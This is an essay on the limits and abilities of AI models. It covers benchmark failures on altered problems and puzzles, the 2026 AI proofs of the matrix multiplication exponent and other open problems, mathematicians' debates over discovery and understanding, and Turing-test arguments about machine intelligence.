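In mathematics and programming, a program can reject a false answer before anyone reads it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Developers can use it to reward correct proofs during training, and afterward they can have the model write many proofs and keep any that pass. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so the system hardly ever accepts a mistake even though the model often makes them.

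People wrote the checker without knowing most of the theorems it would later confirm. In this setting, humans supply the rules of proof and the machines determine which statements are true, which is very different from Kaku's picture of a person supplying the facts.

The method has limits even in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what was intended. Tests of computer code cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a program can pass them without doing what it is supposed to do. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no checker. For those, the best a chatbot can do is search for evidence, which makes its answer about as reliable as the sources it finds. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, which would probably prevent many of the errors the test counts.

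### Small changes to familiar problems

A model can also go wrong when it has all the information it needs. Sean Carroll gave some early examples on his podcast in November 2023, after trying GPT-4. He asked who would usually win at chess if the opposite edges of the board were joined. The two kings would then start on neighboring squares, so White could take Black's king on the first move. GPT-4 missed this and discussed how the change would complicate strategy. He also asked whether he could safely pick up a cast-iron skillet that had been in a hot oven the day before, and GPT-4 warned him about burns. Carroll had chosen questions that resembled common ones but had different answers. He thought GPT-4 was producing the sort of thing people usually write about chess and hot pans.

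A few handpicked questions can't show how common such mistakes are. In October 2024, researchers at Apple ran a more systematic test called GSM-Symbolic. They took 100 grade-school word problems from a popular benchmark and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The solution method stayed the same, so a model that had learned it should have done equally well. Average accuracy fell by between 0.3% and 9.2%, depending on the model. This suggests that some models had partly memorized the original problems, although the best models' accuracy barely fell.

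Models did much worse on another version of the test, which added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by as much as 65.7% for others.

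In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the kiwi problem as an example of how unlike humans these systems are. It may not be the best example, because the Apple study didn't test any people, and children make much the same mistake. Around 1980, French researchers told pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. More than three-quarters of the seven- to nine-year-olds worked out an age from the number of animals. They had learned, as the models apparently had, that a word problem contains the numbers you need. It would be odd to conclude that these children weren't intelligent, but they clearly weren't thinking about the situation the problem described.

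### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, caused a much bigger argument in June 2025. Its researchers gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take at least 7 moves and ten disks take 1,023, because the number of moves for n disks is

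2ⁿ − 1.

The models solved small puzzles, did worse on larger ones and failed completely past a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room to write more. Including a solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. This last result was the hardest to reconcile with the view that the models could reason, since following a procedure should be easier than finding one.

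Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, which had begun as a joke and listed Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. It made three objections.

1. The models had a limit on how much they could write, and the largest towers exceeded it. Some models had even written that they were stopping because the list of moves was too long.
2. Some of the puzzles had no solution. One involved ferrying pairs of people across a river, and with six or more pairs and a boat for three it is impossible. The Apple researchers had counted these as failures.
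3. When asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models could write one.

The second objection is correct, but the first doesn't explain all of the failures. Writing down a move takes roughly ten tokens, so a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000. The models were allowed 64,000, yet they were already failing at ten disks. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments without the impossible puzzles. Models could ferry more than 100 pairs across the river, but they still ran into trouble at around eight disks.

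A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 1,023 moves without a mistake. At 99%, its chance is about 1 in 30,000. Performance can therefore collapse abruptly even if the model follows the rule equally well at every move. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They used a small model that wasn't trained as a reasoning model. They wrote the strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per call, and chose each move by a vote across repeated calls.

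So the puzzle results mostly measured how reliably a model carries out a long procedure, and are weak evidence of whether it grasps the rule. But they did reveal a weakness. The models of mid-2025 did less work as the puzzles got harder, whereas a careful person who was unsure of a move would slow down and check.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding*, also from June 2025, raised a different problem, which is that a model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chooses one that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

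Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the orbit study, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers asked it to recognize examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. Their "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. It was 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions wrong, so a rate of 0.55 means the models got about 28% of them wrong.

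The paper is most useful for explaining why exams work. An examiner can't ask a student to apply a concept in every possible case, but a few well-chosen questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and the questions can be designed to detect those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. Mitchell makes a similar point in The Yale Review, noting that exams for people rely on assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorized thousands of books.

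But the study didn't measure how often people who can define a concept misapply it. Psychology students can explain the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The study also tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and only one of the seven was a reasoning model.

### Easy questions in November 2026

The best evidence on the newest models comes from Google. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

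The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the top five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five score 100% if only one of the 16 answers has to be correct.

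Some drop in score is inevitable when a test requires 16 successes in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, its 97.8% score on a single try would fall to about 70% for 16 in a row. It did far better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions it answered differently across attempts.

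People also made mistakes. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three got right. Even on these, individual answers were right 91% of the time, below the single-try scores of the top five models. Nobody asked the same person the same question several times or tried the variants on people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. "Easy for people" here means that most people can answer the question, and a tired person facing 16 such questions would quite possibly miss one.

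The models do seem to differ from people in where they make errors. Problems with seeing accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The models did best on the mathematical questions and worst on the visual ones, while the order was reversed for people. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

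Longer reasoning helped with symbols much more than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A model can recheck a sum in words, but if it has misread a picture, reasoning for longer may just repeat the mistake.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a much larger gap on tasks such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of the 85 problems (11%), whereas three people averaged 96%. Newer models have since replaced those six, but a model that converts the picture into vectors once and then reasons in text can't look back and forth at the picture, as people do to solve such problems.

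The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* are not typical of everyday use. The exam generally excludes questions that the models tested during its development could answer, so the results show where models are weak. Chatbots should make fewer errors on ordinary questions.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorization

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test meant to reward adapting to something new rather than knowing a lot. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old ones shouldn't help much.

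Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI test for five years, and skeptics often cited it. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet's organization released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Leading models at first scored in the low single digits on the new version, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. People could solve all of them, while leading models scored below 1%. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because it compares the number of moves with a human player's and squares the ratio, so a model that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as a person gets only 1% for it. Still, the models needed far more trial and error than people did, if they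 finished at all. These scores are from early 2026, several model generations ago, and scores on the first two versions of the test went out of date quickly.

### Imitation or uneven competence

Critics see these mistakes as places where imitation breaks down. They argue that a model succeeds when a question is close enough to something in its training data, and that its failure on an altered question shows it never understood the original. Defenders answer that every kind of mind has weaknesses. For example, a pigeon can find its way home over hundreds of miles but will still peck at its own reflection.

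Mitchell doesn't fit neatly on either side. She calls AI "jagged intelligence", and in an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine she described it as an "alien intelligence" that psychologists' methods for studying babies and animals could help to investigate. She compared it to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Thousands of correct answers hadn't revealed that the horse was reacting to slight movements people made as it reached the right number. Investigators discovered this through a control experiment, in which the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

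She also argues in The Yale Review that skill at one task predicts skill at similar ones in people but not in AI. *Humanity's First Exam* partly supports this. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three. But different models tended to fail the same question, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Something about that picture or wording must have caused these failures, so the errors have a pattern, though not one people would expect.

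*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, a 2026 philosophy paper, questions whether imitation rules out competence. It argues that models imitate people thinking out loud, but then test and revise their steps, and that this is a form of reasoning because it solves problems. Similarly, a child who copies the steps of long division and uses them to solve a new problem correctly has done division. The paper accepts that such reasoning is brittle, because it lacks grounding and common sense, but argues that the stochastic parrot metaphor should be dropped.

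One can tell the two readings apart by looking at which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose someone changes an important detail in a well-known riddle. An imitator should give the answer to the original riddle. A system that is trying to solve the new one, but isn't very good at it, should make errors unrelated to the original, such as being off by one. The critic's reading also predicts that, among equally difficult tasks, a model will do better on those whose correct answer is a familiar piece of text.

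The second prediction was clearly true of GPT-4. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. The procedure doesn't depend on the message's content, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A year later the same group found that o1-preview did much better overall but was still more accurate on likely sentences. People probably would be too, since a sentence is easier to decode if you can guess the next word, but a person working carefully letter by letter shouldn't decode unlikely sentences correctly only about a quarter as often.

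Recent figures from Kelly and colleagues bear on the first prediction. About 8% of the wrong answers in their test solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, while in 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. This favors uneven competence. So does the large share of visual errors, because miscounting overlapping keys has little to do with how often people write about keys. But the 8% probably understates the pull of the familiar, because most of the questions had no famous version for a model to repeat. The labels also came from another language model, which read only one wrong answer for each question a model failed. A second labeling model agreed with the first about the cause in 84% of cases.

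People are an imperfect comparison because they make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models share some mechanisms for reasoning about everyday situations. Its participants answered questions such as where Chicago is if Ali is facing it and then turns right. They did poorly on questions about cause and effect, and their answers were moderately consistent when they saw the same questions again, so their mistakes weren't all due to carelessness. In Google's test, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

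The imitation reading explains some errors well, especially in the models of 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor general explanation of the mistakes that leading models make now. Uneven competence fits those mistakes better. Because a model's competence is uneven, people can't judge it as they would judge a person. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, but a model's performance on either task is weak evidence about the other. Ilya Sutskever, who had argued in 2023 that good prediction requires understanding, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that he considered this a fundamental problem.

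## Can generative AI discover anything new?

Kaku told Joe Rogan that the ideas that change how people see the world never come from a chatbot. That could be true even though chatbots rarely copy whole passages. A well-shuffled deck of cards is almost certainly in an order that no deck has been in before, but nobody learns anything from it. A critic can likewise accept that most of a chatbot's sentences are new and still argue that it only rearranges what people already knew, and that this can surprise people but can't add to human knowledge.

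### Explanation and cleverness

David Deutsch thinks recombination leaves out guessing at explanations and then looking for what is wrong with them. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks knowledge grows this way and that data alone never supply an explanation. In his October 2012 essay, he wrote that he had seen thousands of dates in years beginning with "19" and no exceptions. A system that only extended past patterns would have predicted "19" again, but Deutsch wasn't surprised when years started to begin with "20", because he knew how calendars work.

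A good explanation, in his account, is also hard to vary. The ancient Greeks said that winter came because the goddess Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld, but the story would have worked as well with another goddess and another reason. The tilt of the earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also explains why Australia has summer during the European winter.

Deutsch has denied that progress in AI is progress toward AGI, according to *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin's summary of one of Deutsch's talks. More recently, he responded to a question from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing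 motivations". To qualify as AGI, a machine would therefore have to decide for itself what was worth explaining, as well as explain it.

Terence Tao raised a different doubt in his December 2025 post, which distinguished cleverness from intelligence. He defined "general cleverness" as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by "somewhat ad hoc means", which might involve chance or brute force and might be traceable to tricks in the training data. He thought such means could still succeed at more and more tasks, particularly when strict checking removed the failures. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which can lose its wonder once one learns how it was done. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much less closely linked in AI.

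If a model produced a new explanation, that would count against Deutsch's view of such systems, no matter how the model found it. Tao expected useful results but doubted that intelligence produced them, so for him it matters how the model found them.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One result from the fall of 2026 is simple enough to state that an outsider can judge whether it was new. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including inside every language model. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger matrices if you split each one into four blocks, treat it as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks, and multiply the blocks the same way. This takes about n^2.81 steps,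 since log₂ 7 is about 2.81.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. The table shows what each exponent would mean for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Method or value | Exponent | Steps |
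|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Record before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| True value, proved in 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Value many had expected | 2 | 10¹² |

Progress on the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, had become very slow. The last improvement before OpenAI's lowered the upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two papers by an internal OpenAI model. The first, dated October 2, proved that ω is at most 9/4, and the second, dated November 24, proved that it is at least 9/4. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, rather than 2 as commonly expected.

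Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, isolates the idea behind the first paper. It starts from a familiar trick. With ordinary numbers, one can get both 12 × 3 and 12 × 4 from a single multiplication:

12 × 30,004 = 360,048.

The two answers, 36 and 48, sit at opposite ends with zeros between them. Polynomials, treated as lists of coefficients, work the same way. The new construction uses the gap in the middle. It adds a third input, multiplied by a very small quantity ε and positioned so that the middle part of the third product falls into the gap. Nothing else is there, so dividing by ε recovers that part. The rest of the third product overlaps the other two answers, but it also carries the factor ε, and a standard method from 1980 removes it.

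Packing makes the inputs longer, which can cost as much as it saves. Pass generalized the construction to get c + 2 products, one of them partial, from c multiplications, with packed inputs only one coefficient longer. Using this repeatedly, in many variables at once, gives a way to multiply matrices with any exponent above

(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ ln(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The constant factors are so large that nobody will multiply matrices this way in practice.

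Proving that no method can do better was harder, because a proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of. The best earlier lower bounds were of the form 2.5n², which differs from n² only by a constant factor, so they did not rule out an exponent of 2. The model used a proof by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually be smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such method can exist.

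Several mathematicians have since proved the upper bound in different ways. OpenAI's proof showed that fast methods exist but didn't construct one. Pass constructed one, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit method. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the bound for every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A proof checked in Lean, a proof checker, covers the exact value. The Lean version of the theorem leaves out methods that use division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

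No stored text could have contained the answer. Mathematicians had written that the best known upper bound on ω was 2.371 and that its true value was probably 2, so a system that repeated the most common opinion would have given 2. The model did have plenty to build on, including Strassen's theory for comparing such problems and decades of work on polynomials. But nobody had combined these to get 9/4, or proved any lower bound above 2.

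### How many results, and of what kind

The matrix papers belong to a much larger collection that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others.

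Numbers like these depend on which problems one counts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it with internal Claude models in November 2026. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on December 4 by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

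AI does more in mathematics than find counterexamples. A machine can search for these by trying a great many candidates, and a single one is enough to refute a general claim. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped mathematicians find a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for 87 years. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs, which can't be produced by listing examples.

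### Old tricks in new places

The skeptic can reply that these proofs are still made of old parts, and mathematicians who have read them often agree. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding one of his own tricks, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and repeated a common saying among mathematicians, that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again.

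If reusing a trick rules out discovery, then most of what mathematicians do isn't discovery. The writer Arthur Koestler argued in 1964 that creation consists of connecting two lines of thought that nobody had connected before, which he called "bisociation". *AI Creativity* (Pinheiro, 2026) applies this idea to the recent results. Koestler's theory fits Sauer's example well, but it is probably too broad, since people also invent concepts that are hard to describe as combinations of two older ones.

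The comparison with a shuffled deck leaves out selection. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, each using one of a hundred known techniques. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them prove nothing. Someone who knows all hundred techniques still doesn't know the proof, so finding the sequence that works adds to what people know. Shuffling a deck adds no such knowledge, because no order of the cards is better than another.

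Recombination raises a serious question about credit. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Guillen (2026) argues that a new idea in a model's output should be a source of "communal pride" for mathematicians, because it draws on their work. He points to a September 2026 result about equations for fluids. Tristan Buckmaster, one of its co-authors, gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That debt is a good reason to cite them, but it doesn't show that the result was already known. Newton also built on Kepler's work, and Kepler didn't have the law of gravity.

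Some apparent discoveries, however, are retrieval. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, mention AI tools that found overlooked solutions in obscure papers to supposedly open problems. This is useful, but it counts as search. Anyone who wants to claim a discovery has to check the literature first, which can be hard for a minor problem that few people have worked on. An overlooked solution is much less of a worry for ω or the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists had followed both for decades.

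### Search, checking and insight

Tao's distinction suggests a different objection. A model might produce an enormous number of mediocre attempts and succeed because a checker picks out the good one.

The amounts of computing involved make this unlikely as a full explanation. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens. If one attempt takes 20,000 tokens, 20 million is enough for a thousand attempts. Picking the one success out of a thousand supplies about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. At three bits per token, a 20,000-token proof contains about 60,000 bits. The checker can contribute more if it also judges the separate steps, but the model has to propose steps worth judging. The model still fails most of the time, as it did on more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

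It is harder to measure whether such a proof contains insight. Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", the sense that it explains why the theorem is true and which step matters most. They worry that a system trained only for formal correctness will write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean accepted its proofs, but they contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

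The first matrix paper doesn't seem to be odorless. Within four weeks, Pass had identified its key step, generalized it and built a simpler proof around it. He could hardly have done so if the paper were just a long list of correct deductions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) takes the same view of the rest of the October release. He writes of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do many new things with them.

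The November paper is a more mixed case. It contains something like an explanation, because the number 9/4 comes from a geometric picture in which three equal arms meet at a point. By Deutsch's standard this is hard to vary, since unequal arms would give a different number. But as a step toward its main theorem, the model also proved a new lower bound on the size of circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and that researchers had wanted a faster-growing one since the 1970s. A human expert who proved this would very likely have put it in the title, but nobody at OpenAI noticed it before two outside mathematicians did, after publication.

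Klowden and Tao also describe how critics change the test once a machine passes it. Playing chess well counted as a sign of intelligence until chess programs beat the masters, and holding a conversation counted until language models could do it. They suggest that the ability to explain and defend one's creative process still separates people from AI, and they ask whether people would change the test again if a model could do that too. Their March 2026 statement that deep conjectures were out of reach for a fully autonomous AI is already out of date.

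### What the Fields medalists object to

Tao's position had moved by September. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on September 11, contains a declaration that he signed with 24 other Fields Medal winners. It states that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but holds that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new methods, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching to students. A company that rushes to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations leaves that work undone.

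The declaration offers little support for the view that AI can't discover things. It warns that "AI-conceived ideas would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians develop them, which assumes that AI can conceive ideas. The signatories object to what companies are doing to mathematics as a human activity. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the topologist Bill Thurston, who had made the underlying point long before: the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves".

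Some mathematicians reject the premise that understanding has to take its current form. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. People accept the theorem anyway. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. Both replies are reasonable views about what mathematics is for, but neither they nor the declaration settle whether a model that found a proof understood it.

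### Sciences without proofs

Most sciences have nothing like a proof checker. Someone has to do an experiment, and the answer may stay uncertain for years.

The best-known success outside mathematics is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, discusses his work in a dialogue with Manyika. In 2020, contest organizers tested AlphaFold on proteins whose shapes laboratories had found but not yet published, so it couldn't have looked them up. Its predictions received a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which made them about as accurate as many experimental results.

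AlphaFold shows that a neural network can produce new knowledge that only an experiment can check. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. In a dialogue, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Manyika (2026) stress that the models that work well for proteins are specialized. AlphaFold also predicts shapes without giving a theory of how proteins fold, so Deutsch could accept all its predictions and still say that it has explained nothing.

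Evidence on language models is thinner. In February 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist", built on Gemini, on a question that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying: how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days the system's top suggestion matched their unpublished answer, that the DNA takes tails from different viruses. But the team had already reported in 2023 that this DNA uses viral tails, and the system had that paper. It made a good guess by combining findings that people had published separately, and people ran the experiments that confirmed it.

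Software provides more examples. A programmer can confirm a security flaw by making the program misbehave, which is closer to an experiment than to a proof. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI accounts for most of the increase in flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs for moving and encrypting data. For Firefox and Microsoft products, AI received credit for only a small part of the increase. The increase was smaller for more serious flaws. The flaws AI found were real discoveries, but much smaller ones than a new law of nature would be.

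Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the missing step is abduction, which proposes a new hypothesis or axiom to explain something puzzling. 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个"王的猜想"* (2026) ("AI can't come up with the next 'Wang's conjecture'") describes his July 2026 position paper, "LLMs can't jump". Zahavy distinguishes abduction from induction, which finds rules in examples, and deduction, which draws consequences from rules. His example is Einstein, who realized in 1907 that a person in a closed elevator couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Zahavy argues that a language model with only the knowledge of that time would not have thought of the elevator.

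He may be right, but his argument treats mathematics as more purely deductive than it is. Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one usually requires guessing which new objects will help, and the proof in the November paper required inventing several. Researchers could test the elevator case more directly by training a model only on text from before 1907, although having less text would handicap the model. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1907 had missed the idea too.

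### Who chose the problems

The 2026 results do least to meet Deutsch's other condition, that a thinker choose its own problems. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and asked for the value of ω, and OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems in the October collection. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reports that a colleague made this point within a week of the news about the Riemann hypothesis. The colleague said AI was incapable of real creativity because no AI had come up with a question as important as the hypothesis.

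Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and it is far too strict a test of creativity, because hardly any mathematician has posed such a question either. But the colleague did identify a real gap. Supervisors spend years trying to teach students to choose good problems, and there is no automatic check for this skill, so developers can't easily reward it in training. A fairer test would be to have a model propose problems in a field and then count, some years later, how many of those problems mathematicians had found worth working on.

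## Is performance enough to call a system intelligent?

A critic who thinks intelligence requires more than results could accept that a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that the model is intelligent. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave the classic argument for judging intelligence by results.

### From Turing to *Nature*

In 1950 Turing decided that the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, a machine would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

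In a Turing test study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did actual people, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The model had instructions to play a particular character. Without them, judges picked it only 36% of the time. The model had the same knowledge either way, so the test partly measures how well a system plays a character.

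Behavior still matters. Harnad (1991) points out in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that the only sure way to know whether another body has a mind would be to be that body, so in practice everyone relies on some form of Turing test.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist applied this reasoning to current models and answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from the usual informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They ask for abilities in many areas (breadth) and strong performance in those areas (depth). They set no exact threshold and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

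People judge one another's intelligence by behavior, without looking inside the head, and Chen and colleagues think they should judge models the same way. They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, then olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and finally revolutionary discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and they didn't require the third because hardly any person reaches it. They concluded that general intelligence best explains this performance.

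They also answer common objections. They grant that models don't set their own goals, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered questions accurately, would be intelligent even if it never acted on its own initiative. To the objection that models need far more data than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays just as well as one who took a year. They answer the objection that models make false statements by pointing out that people have false memories too.

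Philosophers objected to these quick replies in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Will Conner thought it plausible that *general* intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and the oracle example doesn't rule that out. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by human tasks, then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that need a body.

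### The lookup table

The oracle is also an awkward example because critics have long used something very like it to show the opposite. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that can reply sensibly in any typed conversation lasting an hour. A huge team of programmers has written out every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

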